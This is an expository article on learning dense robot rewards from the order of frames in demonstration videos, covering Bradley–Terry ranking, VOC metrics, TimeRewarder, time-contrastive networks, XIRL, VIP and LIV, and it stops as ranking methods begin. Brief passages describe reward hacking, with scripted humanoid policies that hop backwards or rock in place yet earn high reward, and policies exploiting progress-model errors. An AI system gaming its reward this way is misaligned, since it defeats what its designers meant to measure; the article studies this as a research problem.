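# Learning rewards from the order of frames in a demonstration

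## Rewards, demonstrations and the order of frames

Methods that learn rewards from frame order, used mostly in robotics, turn videos of a task into a training signal for a machine that is learning the task. In a video of somebody opening a drawer, frames near the end usually show the drawer closer to open than frames near the beginning. A frame's position is therefore a rough label of how far the task has progressed, and every video file already contains it. A program can fit a scoring function to these labels and then use the scores to train a robot. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, trace these methods from early work on image representations and time order to current systems built on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

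### Reinforcement learning, with a drawer

The scores are used in reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. For example, a robot arm might learn to open a drawer. At each time step, the arm receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. After each action, it receives a number called the *reward*. One attempt to open the drawer is a *rollout*, and training adjusts the policy so that the arm collects more reward per rollout.

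Later rewards usually count for less. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, write the quantity that the agent tries to maximise as the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. A common choice for γ is 0.99. Suppose the reward is 1 at the moment the drawer is open and 0 at every other step. An arm that is 100 steps from opening the drawer can then expect 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Ten steps from opening it, the figure is about 0.90. This expected total from a given state onwards is the *value* of the state. Value climbs steadily during a successful attempt even though the reward stays at zero almost to the end, and a score taken from frame order can stand in for it, provided the demonstrator was making headway all along.

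A reward that arrives only at success is *sparse*. It is easy to specify but hard to learn from, because an untrained arm moves more or less at random, seldom touches the handle and almost never pulls it. Nearly every rollout therefore earns zero, whether or not the gripper touched the handle. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) describes this kind of reward as extremely sparse and inefficient for training. A *dense* reward carries information at most steps, for instance by rising as the gripper nears the handle.

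### What it takes to write a dense reward

The traditional way to get a dense reward is to write one. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, includes drawer opening, and its reward for that task is one of the shortest in the set:

R = 5 × (closeness of the handle to its target + closeness of the gripper to the handle)

Each closeness term equals 1 inside a tolerance and decreases outside it. The tolerance is 0.02 for the handle. For the gripper it is 0.01, applied after the formula triples the error along two of the three axes. A person chose all of these numbers. The formula also needs the exact positions of the gripper, handle and target at every step, which a simulator can supply but a camera in a kitchen can't supply directly. For this reason, the robotics thesis *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) rejected Meta-World's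 dense rewards as unrealistic and trained on the sparse success signal instead.

The benchmark's history gives some idea of the work involved in writing rewards. According to McLean and colleagues, the developers adapted all the first rewards from a single function for carrying an object past a wall, deleting steps to suit other tasks. On some tasks, no amount of optimisation with these rewards produced a policy with a high success rate. The developers then wrote 50 mostly new functions. With these, PPO, a standard training algorithm, reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks, given 20 million time steps. The choice of reward greatly affects the result. When McLean and colleagues ran one algorithm, PaCo, on the same ten tasks with both sets, it succeeded 26.2% of the time with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new.

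Researchers seem to write most rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts of how researchers arrived at the rewards in eight publications. In all eight cases, they had adjusted weights or terms by hand until the trained policy looked satisfactory. Each adjustment requires training another policy. Language models can now do much of the rewriting, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that automate the loop of proposing a reward, training, evaluating and revising.

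A finished dense reward can still measure the wrong thing. In the same work, the researchers scripted two policies for a simulated humanoid, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned at least 75% of the benchmark's hand-written reward on tasks meant to test walking and crawling. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

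### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

Showing how to do a task is often easier than writing a reward function for it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from *demonstrations*, recordings of the task done successfully, and searches for a reward that makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. Many rewards meet this condition. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) give the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes any demonstration optimal because no behaviour can earn more. Researchers add assumptions to narrow the choice. Maximum-entropy methods, for example, assume that the probability of a demonstration grows exponentially with its total reward.

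A reward with the right optimum can still be of little use to a learner that is far from it. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that there are tasks in which an inferred reward makes the expert's policy optimal yet gives equal totals to two other policies, one far worse than the other. For the drawer, the reward could be 1 whenever the camera image matches some frame of the demonstration and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator would get the highest total, but an untrained arm would get 0 whether its gripper stopped a finger's width short of the handle or swung at the ceiling, which is the sparse reward problem again. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, criticize most inverse reinforcement learning for producing rewards that are correct at the optimum but poorly shaped everywhere else.

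### A label for every pair of frames

Their remedy uses the order of events, which matching against demonstrations ignores. In any pair of frames from a successful video, the later one gets the label "preferred", without a human having to judge them. A video with T frames contains T(T − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 frames of somebody opening a drawer yield 4,950 comparisons. The method needs no record of the actions behind the video, such as motor commands or joint angles. Because the comparisons cover the whole task, a score that satisfies them must rise on the way to the handle as well as during the pull, where the sparse reward gives no signal.

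This approach compares frames within a demonstration, while two older methods from Brown and colleagues, T-REX and D-REX, rank whole trajectories. T-REX learns from attempts that a person or some other outside source has ranked from worst to best. D-REX makes its own ranking by adding more and more noise to a copied policy. It assumes that more noise always means worse performance, which may not hold in more complex domains, according to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026).

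Learning from frame order also assumes that progress on the task follows time. A *time-derived label* is any label computed only from a frame's position in its video. Such a label is always correct about time, but its accuracy about the drawer depends on how closely progress followed time in that recording.

### From comparisons to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

A label such as "frame 40 beats frame 10" contains no number, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s. It assigns each item i a score uᵢ and sets

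P(i beats j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

Suppose a network scores frame 40 at 2.0 and frame 10 at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives frame 40 a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), about 0.82, of being the preferred frame. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true order. This loss is about 0.20 here. If the two scores were swapped, the true order would have a probability of about 0.18 and the loss would be about 1.70, so training would correct the scores much more strongly.

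The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 0.82, so comparisons alone can't determine where zero lies. Anyone who wants to use the scores as rewards has to set the zero point some other way.

### Checking the order: Spearman correlation and VOC

Once a network produces scores, researchers want to know whether the scores put the frames of a new video in the right order. The standard tool is the *Spearman rank correlation*. It replaces the numbers in two lists by their ranks and then takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks, which gives a result between −1 for exactly opposite orders and 1 for identical ones. Without ties it reduces to

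ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the length of the lists and d is the difference in rank for each item. Compare the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with the list 10, 20, 1000, 30. The ranks of the second list are 1, 2, 4, 3, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The size of the 1000 has no effect. A 31 in its place would give the same answer.

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced *value-order correlation*, or VOC, which is the rank correlation between a model's predicted values and the true order of frames in an expert video. Suppose five frames of the drawer video, in order, receive the scores 0.05, 0.30, 0.25, 0.70 and 0.95. These scores put the second and third frames in the wrong order and the rest in the right place. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so with n = 5 the VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Measuring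 VOC requires no robot or policy training, but a model that merely counted frames would score a perfect 1.

Papers calculate VOC differently, so their figures aren't necessarily comparable. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses Spearman correlation with normalised time and assigns zero to a model whose output never changes. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) averages VOC over clean successes only, excluding videos in which the robot fails or has to retry. The results table in *Robometer* (2026) has "VOC" in its heading but contains Pearson correlations of the raw scores. A model that scores five frames at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.95 has a Spearman correlation of 1 with time but a Pearson correlation of about 0.73.

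### From video to policy in four stages

Nearly all the methods covered here share one pipeline: time labels, a progress model, a reward formula and policy training. Something can go wrong at every stage. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because each of its stages is simple. With 100 demonstration videos per task, it reached nearly perfect success on nine of ten Meta-World tasks, outperforming the benchmark's own hand-written dense rewards.

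1. Time labels. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, TimeRewarder's label is (v − u)/(T − 1). In a drawer video of 101 frames, the step from frame 11 to frame 41 gets 0.30, and the same pair in reverse gets −0.30. If the demonstrator spent those 30 frames fumbling at the handle, the label is still 0.30.

2. Progress model. A network learns to predict the label from the images; in general a *progress model* is any learned function that scores a frame, a pair of frames or a clip by how far the task has advanced. Some images are ambiguous. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches out to open a drawer and later draws back after putting something inside. The two moments can look identical on camera although one is four steps from the end and the other is one step from it, and a network that sees single frames will settle on an average of 2.5. The network may also give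 nearly arbitrary scores to *off-distribution* states, those unlike anything in the videos.

3. Reward formula. The model's output has to become a reward for each step. TimeRewarder uses the predicted distance between the current frame and the next, plus a bonus for success. Other formulas pay out the score itself, and then an arm that holds the drawer nine tenths open can collect 0.9 at every step for as long as the rollout lasts. *Potential-based shaping*, which adds the discounted change in a score to the task reward, is a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

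4. Policy training. A reinforcement learning algorithm now looks for behaviour that earns a high reward, which includes any behaviour that the progress model scores too generously. Yang and colleagues warn that a policy trained naively on frame rankings will exploit errors in off-distribution states, and they add a penalty for straying from the demonstrations. Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as poor exploration. For the same reason, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a policy that improves is no proof that the score behind it tracks progress faithfully.

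## When a later frame is a better one

A short derivation shows that later frames are always closer to completion when the demonstrator takes the shortest route to a fixed goal. Most real videos violate at least one of these conditions.

### Counting down to the goal

Liu and colleagues give the derivation in *TimeRewarder*. Suppose the arm pays a cost of 1 for every step on which the drawer is not yet open, so r = −1 before the goal and r = 0 at the goal. Suppose also that transitions are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The value of the best policy, V*, then satisfies the Bellman equation:

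V*(s) = r(s) + γ × (V* of the best state within one step's reach)

At the goal, V* is 0. An optimal demonstrator always moves to the best state within reach, so the other values follow by counting back from the last frame, T. The frame before it has a value of −1, the one before that has −1 − γ, and in general

V*(t) = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹)

Without discounting (γ = 1), every term in the bracket is 1, so the value of a frame, V*(t) = −(T − t), is minus the number of steps left.

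The frames of a five-frame video therefore have values of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, which increase with time. Adding 4 and dividing by 4 turns these into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which are the frames' relative positions in the video. Under these conditions, the time label is the optimal value, rescaled. With γ = 0.9, the values are −3.44, −2.71, −1.90, −1 and 0. They still increase with time, but the gaps between them grow from 0.73 to 1.

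### Does a positive reward make value rise?

In Rank2Reward, Yang and colleagues make the looser assumption that the unknown true reward is above some small positive number everywhere. They write that this "suggests" that the values of optimal policies increase along a trajectory.

It doesn't follow. Neighbouring frames are linked by V(t) = r + γV(t+1), so V(t+1) = (V(t) − r)/γ. This is larger than V(t) only if

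r < (1 − γ)V(t)

With γ = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so value rises only where the reward is negative. If the reward is a constant 1 and three steps are left, the values are 3, 2 and 1. They fall because the arm has less reward left to collect at each step.

For γ below 1, (1 − γ)V(t) is a weighted average of the rewards from frame t onwards, counting rewards after the attempt ends as zero. Value rises as long as the current reward is below that average, which means that better rewards lie ahead. With a constant positive reward, value never rises. It falls over time if the attempt ends, and stays flat if the reward continues forever.

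Several common reward structures do meet it:

- A cost per step until the goal works for any γ.
- A single reward at success works if γ is below 1, as in the earlier drawer example with γ = 0.99. With γ = 1, every frame of a successful video has the same value.
- A positive reward works if it grows towards the goal and the arm keeps collecting the highest amount after reaching it. With 0.1 per step before the drawer is open, 1 per step forever afterwards and γ = 0.9, the last three frames before the goal have values of 7.56, 8.29 and 9.10, and the goal has 10.

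The last of these satisfies Yang and colleagues' assumption, but value rises because the reward grows, not because it is positive. Adding a constant to every reward raises all values equally in a task that never ends, so their order stays the same, but it can reverse the order in a task that ends at the goal. For example, adding 2 to a reward of −1 per step makes it +1, and the values fall again as the agent nears the goal.

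This does not undermine the method itself. Its labels come directly from the order of the frames, and Yang and colleagues also assume that demonstrations are optimal and make steady progress towards the goal. Those assumptions are enough to justify the labels without any claim about the sign of the reward.

### What the video has to be like

According to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), the assumption that progress increases over time holds on successful demonstrations. But a successful demonstration can still lose progress partway through, as when someone opens the drawer, lets it slide shut and opens it again. The derivation therefore also requires a near-optimal pace, frames that reveal the state of the task, and a single goal.

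When an attempt fails, the labels are wrong at the end, where they are highest. If the gripper slips off the handle and the arm waves about until time runs out, the waving gets labels close to 1. For *π\*0.6*, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) add a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt, which gives the frames in that attempt low values however late they come.

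Leaving out the failures creates a subtler problem when the same action can have different outcomes. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) describes a choice between two routes. One reaches the goal in two steps with probability p and otherwise leads to a dead end. The other takes three steps and always works. In a collection of successful videos, the risky route always takes two steps, so it looks better even if it fails 99 times in 100.

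An uneven pace matters most when a model learns from several videos at once. In T-shirt folding, the time needed to flatten the shirt varies a great deal. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fully flattened shirt can get time labels anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose flattening takes 5 seconds in one video and 80 in another, and folding then takes 20 seconds in both. The flattened shirt gets a label of 5/25 = 0.2 in the first video and 80/100 = 0.8 in the second, though it looks the same in both.

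The number of seconds left would be 20 in both. Dividing by the length of each video lets a delay at the start distort every label after it. Amin and colleagues instead divide the remaining steps by the maximum episode length for the task, which avoids this distortion. A delay during the folding would still change the label of the flattened shirt.

Frames also have to show the state of the task. If two stages look alike, as with the hand at the drawer, a model will average their labels. Memory can help the model distinguish them. In *Rethink Before You Execute*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a progress monitor on plain time labels but also give it its previous estimate and a summary of what came before.

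Labels can cancel out when the videos show different goals. Suppose half the videos show somebody opening the drawer and the other half show somebody closing it. A frame with the drawer nearly open is labeled better than a frame with it half open in the first group, and worse in the second. With equal numbers of each label, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the two frames have the same score. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reward learned from such comparisons may depend on whether a single consistent score can represent them. Giving the model the goal as well, as text or an image, separates the two tasks.

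### Learning from a demonstrator who is not optimal

People seldom take the shortest route, so the time remaining in their videos estimates the value of their own way of doing the task. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, train a model to predict "steps-to-go", the number of steps until the robot reaches the goal. They show that with a reward of −1 per step, the expected number of steps-to-go is minus the undiscounted value of the policy that produced the data, however good or bad that policy was. If the demonstrator usually takes 40 steps from a position where 10 would be enough, the correct prediction is 40.

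The demonstrator's value and the optimal value can rank states differently. Suppose the demonstrator is clumsy when approaching the handle from the right and takes 30 steps from there, compared with 15 from the left. The best policy might need 8 steps from the right and 12 from the left, but a score learned from the videos would still send the arm to the left.

A policy trained on such a score can still outperform the demonstrator. In a toy navigation problem, Ghasemipour and colleagues made the demonstrator visit five waypoints before heading for the target. A policy trained to copy the demonstrator's actions took the same detours. When they then rewarded the policy for reducing the predicted steps-to-go, it quickly came close to the optimal route without receiving the true reward. Policies may outperform the demonstrator by less in real tasks because, by the researchers' analysis, the reward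 favours states from which the demonstrator does well and so keeps the policy near them.

Learning from many imperfect videos also allows the score to go down. Within a single successful video, the number of steps left falls by one per frame, even while the demonstrator fumbles. But similar frames appear in other videos with other labels, and a model tends to give similar frames similar predictions. In one attempt at inserting a peg into a socket, the predicted number of steps left rose when the robot dropped the peg, stayed high while the robot held it at an unsuitable angle, and fell once the robot had the chance to grasp it again.

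Amin and colleagues apply the same idea to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then to the robot's own attempts. They describe their value model as a Monte Carlo estimator, meaning that it learns from the total reward observed in each complete attempt. It estimates the value of the policy that the dataset represents, and that policy changes as the robot's attempts are added to the human demonstrations. A half-folded shirt can therefore get a different value after another round of training, even though it is no closer to being folded.

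### Three strengths of the claim

"Later is better" can mean that later frames are better on average, that the later frame is better in every pair, or that equal stretches of time bring equal progress. Methods differ in which of these assumptions they rely on.

The weakest assumption, that later frames are better on average, suits tasks in which the demonstrator has to search. In *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020) assume only that a later state typically has a higher reward than an earlier one. Their model treats the outcome of each comparison as random, with odds that depend on the difference between the two rewards. Training therefore penalizes a drop in reward from an earlier state to a later one but doesn't rule it out.

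They compared ranking with labels that rise linearly over time, using simulated grid worlds with five demonstrations each and 100 different layouts. When the demonstrator went straight to the target, policies based on ranking earned an average return of 9.51, against 7.39 for linear labels. When the demonstrator had to search first, the averages were 7.42 and 2.77. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations between about 4 and 6, but adding a search reduced the average return far more for linear labels than for ranking.

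The coin toss provides this tolerance only if the model also gives similar images similar scores, so that a poor view seen late in one search scores about the same as poor views seen early in others. When Burke and colleagues trained the network on real ultrasound images without making it reconstruct its input, the score essentially just rose with time, and it agreed with human rankings of the images about as well as the linear labels did.

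Ranking methods such as Rank2Reward label the later frame in every pair as the better one, so a single retry is enough to make some labels wrong. They can still cope with an uneven pace, because a pair gets the same label whether its frames are 5 or 50 apart. RoboValue notes that VOC, a test that also compares ranks, has the same advantage.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* measures this on four real-robot tasks in which annotators marked when a demonstrator began to correct a mistake. A value model trained on the number of steps to success had a VOC of 0.985 on clean videos. Yet it scored the state before a mistake above the state at the retry only 29.6% of the time, so it usually gave the higher score to the later, worse state. The model that reacted to the dropped peg had a similar training target, so the target alone doesn't determine whether a model detects a mistake. A dropped peg may be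 easier to see than a slightly misaligned block.

Methods that predict t/T or the time between two frames, including TimeRewarder, rely on the strongest version of this assumption, that equal time means equal progress. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that t/T always increases by H/T over a fixed horizon of H frames, so it can't separate the actions that folded the cloth from those that undid a fold. *UR-VC* instead treats t/T as true progress plus a timing error specific to each video, and reduces the error by averaging over similar frames from other videos. It therefore needs t/T to match true progress only on average.

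Whether equal spacing makes sense also depends on what "progress" means. If it means the optimal time remaining, every step counts equally by definition. But a reward for opening drawers is usually meant to track the physical state. Suppose the gripper takes 80 frames to reach the handle and 20 to pull the drawer open. Halfway through the video, the label is about 0.5 even though the drawer hasn't moved.

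## Rewards from distance in a representation trained on time

A method can use the timing of frames without assuming that later frames are better. It can assume only that frames from the same moment show the same stage of the task and that frames from different moments show different stages. A network trained on this assumption turns each image into a short list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The reward is then based on the distance between two embeddings.

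### Time-contrastive networks

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained such a network on groups of three frames:

1. The *anchor* can be any frame, such as one of a hand tilting a bottle over a cup.
2. The *positive* is a frame that should lie close to the anchor. In the multi-view version, it comes from a second camera filming at the same moment.
3. The *negative* comes from the same recording at a different moment.

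If f(x) is the embedding of image x, the network has to satisfy

‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² + margin < ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖²

The margin is 0.2. Suppose the squared distances are 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative. The left side of the inequality is then 0.7, which exceeds the right side by 0.1, so training pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away. Once the inequality holds, the three frames add nothing to this *triplet loss*.

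The positive may look very different from the anchor because it was filmed from another position, while the negative may look almost the same as the anchor. The network therefore can't rely on the background or the lighting. It needs features that are visible from both cameras and change over time, such as the amount of liquid in the cup.

The single-view version needs only one camera. It takes positive frames from within 0.2 seconds of the anchor frame and negative frames from more than 0.4 seconds away.

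To train a robot, Sermanet and colleagues compare its attempt with one demonstration, frame by frame. If vₜ is the embedding of frame t of the demonstration and wₜ is the embedding of the robot's camera image at step t, the reward is

R = −a‖wₜ − vₜ‖² − b√(ε + ‖wₜ − vₜ‖²)

where a and b are weights and ε is a small constant. The squared term matters most when the robot is far from the demonstration, and the square root keeps the signal strong when it is close.

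In the main experiment, a real robot arm learned to pour beads into a container. The network trained on about 20 minutes each of people pouring, people handling cups and bottles in other ways, and robot arms moving cups. The reward came from a single video of a person pouring liquid. After ten rounds of ten attempts, the arm poured consistently. A simulated arm learned to move plates from one dish rack to another in the same number of attempts.

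The robot needed the second camera to learn pouring. It failed with the single-view network, which was trained on the same recordings. A separate test on human pouring videos suggests why. For each frame of one video, the researchers found the nearest frame of another video in the embedding space and measured how far it was from the correct stage. The average error was 18.8% for the multi-view network, 25.8% for the single-view network and 28.1% for frames picked at random. Training on closeness in time alone therefore did little to match stages across videos.

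### Why tracking needs a shared clock

Neither version learns the direction in which the task proceeds. Playing every training video backwards would leave the triplet loss unchanged, because any two frames would still be the same distance apart in time. Yang and colleagues, in their comparison with Rank2Reward, say that the space contains no notion of progress towards a goal.

The direction comes entirely from the demonstration the robot tracks, and step t of the attempt has to match frame t of the video. Suppose the embedding is simply a position along the task, and the demonstration passes through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. One arm works twice as fast and then waits at the goal, passing through 0, 2, 4, 4 and 4. Another starts one step late and runs out of time, passing through 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Counting only the squared distances, the fast arm gets a total of −6 and the late arm −4, so the arm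 that never reaches the goal gets the higher reward.

Measuring the distance to the last frame instead would remove the need for a shared clock, but the triplet loss doesn't control that distance well. Once a negative is outside the margin, the loss stops pushing it away, so a frame from the start of the task may be no further from the goal than one from the middle. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained a time-contrastive network on 100 simulated demonstrations of opening a sliding door. On a new demonstration, the distance to the last frame repeatedly rose and fell on the way to the goal. An arm that follows such a reward can get stuck at any of the dips in distance.

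### Matching stages across videos

Temporal cycle-consistency, which Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*, aligns videos that run at different speeds. To match frame 10 of one video to a second video, the method averages all the second video's embeddings, with weights proportional to exp(−distance²), so that the nearest frames count most. It then weights the first video's frames in the same way by their distance from that average, and calculates the expected frame number μ. The round trip should end at frame 10, so the simplest loss is (μ − 10)². If the return trip gives equal weight to frames 10 and 14 and none to the others, then μ = 12 and the loss is 4. The paper's version also divides the squared error by the variance of the return weights and penalises a wide spread.

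The match can be anywhere in the second video, so one demonstrator can take three times as long as another. The loss uses frame numbers only to check whether matching back to the first video returns to the starting frame. Reversing all the videos would leave this loss unchanged too, so something else must determine which direction counts as progress.

Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, take it from the ends of the videos. They average the embeddings of all the last frames to get a goal g, and the reward for a state s is

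r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where φ is the trained network and κ is the average distance from the first frame to the goal. In the example with the two arms, the goal is 4. Leaving out κ, the fast arm now gets −20 and the late arm −46, so finishing early pays.

Zakka and colleagues tested whether this reward works for a robot shaped differently from the demonstrators. In a simulated sweeping task, a gripper and three sticks of different lengths each pushed three objects into a target zone. The gripper's demonstrations took more than twice as long as the longest stick's. For each agent, the researchers trained the network on videos of the other three, then used the reward to train that agent. XIRL outperformed the other learned rewards, including one from a single-view time-contrastive network. The reward also gave partial credit to a failed attempt at opening a drawer, in which the arm approached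 the drawer and then collided with it. All the policies ran in simulation, although some of the rewards came from videos of real people.

XIRL assumes that every video ends in success. A failed attempt would shift the average goal towards a state where the task is unfinished. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) covers the case where some demonstrations fail. The distance to g is also not guaranteed to shrink steadily. Cycle-consistency requires matching stages to lie close together and different stages to be distinguishable, but it allows a path that curves away from the goal before reaching it.

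### VIP: distance as value

Value-implicit pre-training, or VIP, the method that Ma, Sodhani and colleagues propose, puts the goal into the training loss. The goal is an image g, and the value of an image o is minus its distance from the goal:

V(o; g) = −d(o), where d(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

The function d is meant to give the discounted number of steps left, as in the earlier derivation with a reward of −1 per step. On an optimal path, consecutive frames o and o′ should therefore satisfy d(o) = 1 + γd(o′).

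During training, VIP cuts a random stretch out of a video and treats its last frame as the goal. In the form that the code uses, the loss is

L = (1 − γ) × mean of d(o₀) + log(mean of exp(1 + γd(o′) − d(o)))

where o₀ is the first frame of the stretch. The first term pulls the start and the goal together. The exponent in the second is the amount by which d(o) falls short of 1 + γd(o′), so this term pushes earlier frames away from the goal. Between them, the two terms are meant to produce a distance that decreases smoothly over the video. Ma and colleagues prove that it decreases at every step of an optimal path if the distances equal the optimal values exactly.

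The reward is the change in distance:

R(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) = d(oₜ) − d(oₜ₊₁)

Moving closer to the goal image earns a positive reward, standing still earns zero and moving away earns a negative reward. One limitation is that distance is the same in both directions, while the number of steps between two images may not be. For example, an arm can spill a cup of beads in a second but need minutes to pick them up.

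VIP's network learned from about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos recorded around the world. The clips included no robots. Ma and colleagues then used the frozen network as a reward in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, each from three camera angles. A planner that tried out action sequences in the simulator and kept those with the highest reward solved about 30% of the tasks. With more sequences to choose from, it solved 44%, while rewards from other networks often led to worse results as the search grew. Reinforcement learning with VIP's reward succeeded 40% of the time. With a sparse reward for success instead, it solved none of the tasks, even though the policy still used VIP's embeddings as input.

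On a real robot arm, rewards from VIP set how closely the policy copied each step of roughly 20 to 30 recorded attempts per task. Compared with copying every step equally, this raised success from 50% to 100% for closing a drawer, from 50% to 90% for pushing a bottle, from 10% to 60% for placing a toy melon on a plate and from 20% to 90% for folding a towel. Each figure comes from only ten trials. Rewards from R3M, a network trained on the same human videos with a time-contrastive loss and language descriptions, gave success rates of 80%, 70%, 0% and 0% on the same four tasks, in that order. A VIP network trained only on the robot's recordings failed on every task, so the large collection of human videos was essential.

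These results made VIP a standard baseline. Newer methods have overtaken it, including TimeRewarder in Liu and colleagues' own comparison.

### LIV: a sentence as the goal

A goal image is awkward to supply if nobody has done the task in that room yet. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network that places sentences in the same space as images, so the reward can measure progress towards a written goal such as "apple in black pot".

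LIV's loss adds a matching term to VIP's loss for image goals. This term pulls the last frame of a video towards the video's description and pushes the last frames of other videos away from that description. CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, learns in a similar way. If every video consisted of one image repeated, VIP's loss with a sentence as the goal would reduce to the matching term plus a constant.

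The researchers trained LIV on 90,000 video segments of people working in kitchens. In a video of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, the distance to the goal rose midway through, when the robot lifted the hat higher than necessary. But rewards from sentences worked poorly without data from the robot's own setting. A planner using them succeeded 1.3% of the time in the simulated kitchen and 29.7% on Meta-World. After further training on videos from each environment, the success rates rose to 20.0% and 55.2%.

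### Does VIP's loss have a minimum?

In an appendix to *TimeRewarder*, Liu and colleagues argue that VIP's loss has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing it forever by making the distances larger. They use the formula from VIP's code because the equation printed in the VIP paper has the opposite sign on both distances in the exponent. The paper's derivation gives the code's version. Minimising the printed version would place all frames at a single point.

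The argument uses one video with N steps, from o₀ to the goal o_N. Set the distances to

d(oₜ) = c(1 − γᴺ⁻ᵗ)/(1 − γ)

for some positive number c. With c = 1, these are the correct discounted numbers of steps left. For any c, each frame satisfies γd(oₜ₊₁) − d(oₜ) = −c, so every exponent equals 1 − c. The first term of the loss is c(1 − γᴺ), and the total is

L = c(1 − γᴺ) + 1 − c = 1 − cγᴺ

The loss falls without limit as c grows. For the five-frame video from the earlier derivation, with γ = 0.9, the correct distances are 3.44, 2.71, 1.90, 1 and 0, and they give a loss of 0.34. Multiplying the distances by 10 lowers the loss to −5.56, and multiplying them by 100 lowers it to −64.6.

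The algebra is right except for a misprinted exponent in one intermediate line. The exponential penalises a distance that is too small but keeps rewarding one that is too large, and the first term is too weak to stop the distance from growing. The problem arises because VIP's derivation assumes that the optimal values are already known and then minimises over the embedding alone. In practice, the embedding determines the values, so they need not be optimal.

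Most of the differences between VIP's real training and this one-video example don't help. VIP treats any later frame as a possible goal, but points in a space with enough dimensions can have the distances above for every pair of frames at once. The second term also includes pairs of frames from other videos, but a flexible enough network can satisfy these by placing different videos far apart.

If a video contains two identical consecutive frames, they must be equally far from the goal, so the loss for that video alone can't fall below 1 − log N. In a large collection, however, most training batches would contain no such pair. VIP's settings also include a penalty on large weights, which works against the growth. Liu and colleagues' proof omits this penalty, so it doesn't establish whether the full training objective has a minimum.

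The objection may matter less for the reward than it sounds, because multiplying all distances by c keeps the frames in the same order and multiplies every reward by c. Liu and colleagues observed that when VIP learned useful embeddings, the distances looked like the correct solution times a constant, and training appeared to converge. The scale still has to suit the rest of the system, for example when a fixed bonus for success is added to the reward. Their broader complaint that VIP is difficult to optimise reliably is based on experience with training it as well as on the proof.

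Squaring the error in d(o) = 1 + γd(o′) would penalize distances that are too large as much as those that are too small, so the loss would have a minimum of zero. Ma and colleagues tried this in 2022, without the term that pulls the start towards the goal. In the simulated kitchen, the resulting representation beat the earlier ones when the arm started near the object, but was far less effective than VIP when the arm started further away.

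LIV avoids the problem by replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. It divides the similarity by 1 − γ, so the result always lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), and the loss can't fall without limit.

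## Rewards from ranking pairs of frames

A reward based on distance needs a reference point, such as a goal image, a sentence or a demonstration synchronized with the robot. Ranking methods instead score each frame on its own, using a function trained on the pairwise comparisons described earlier.

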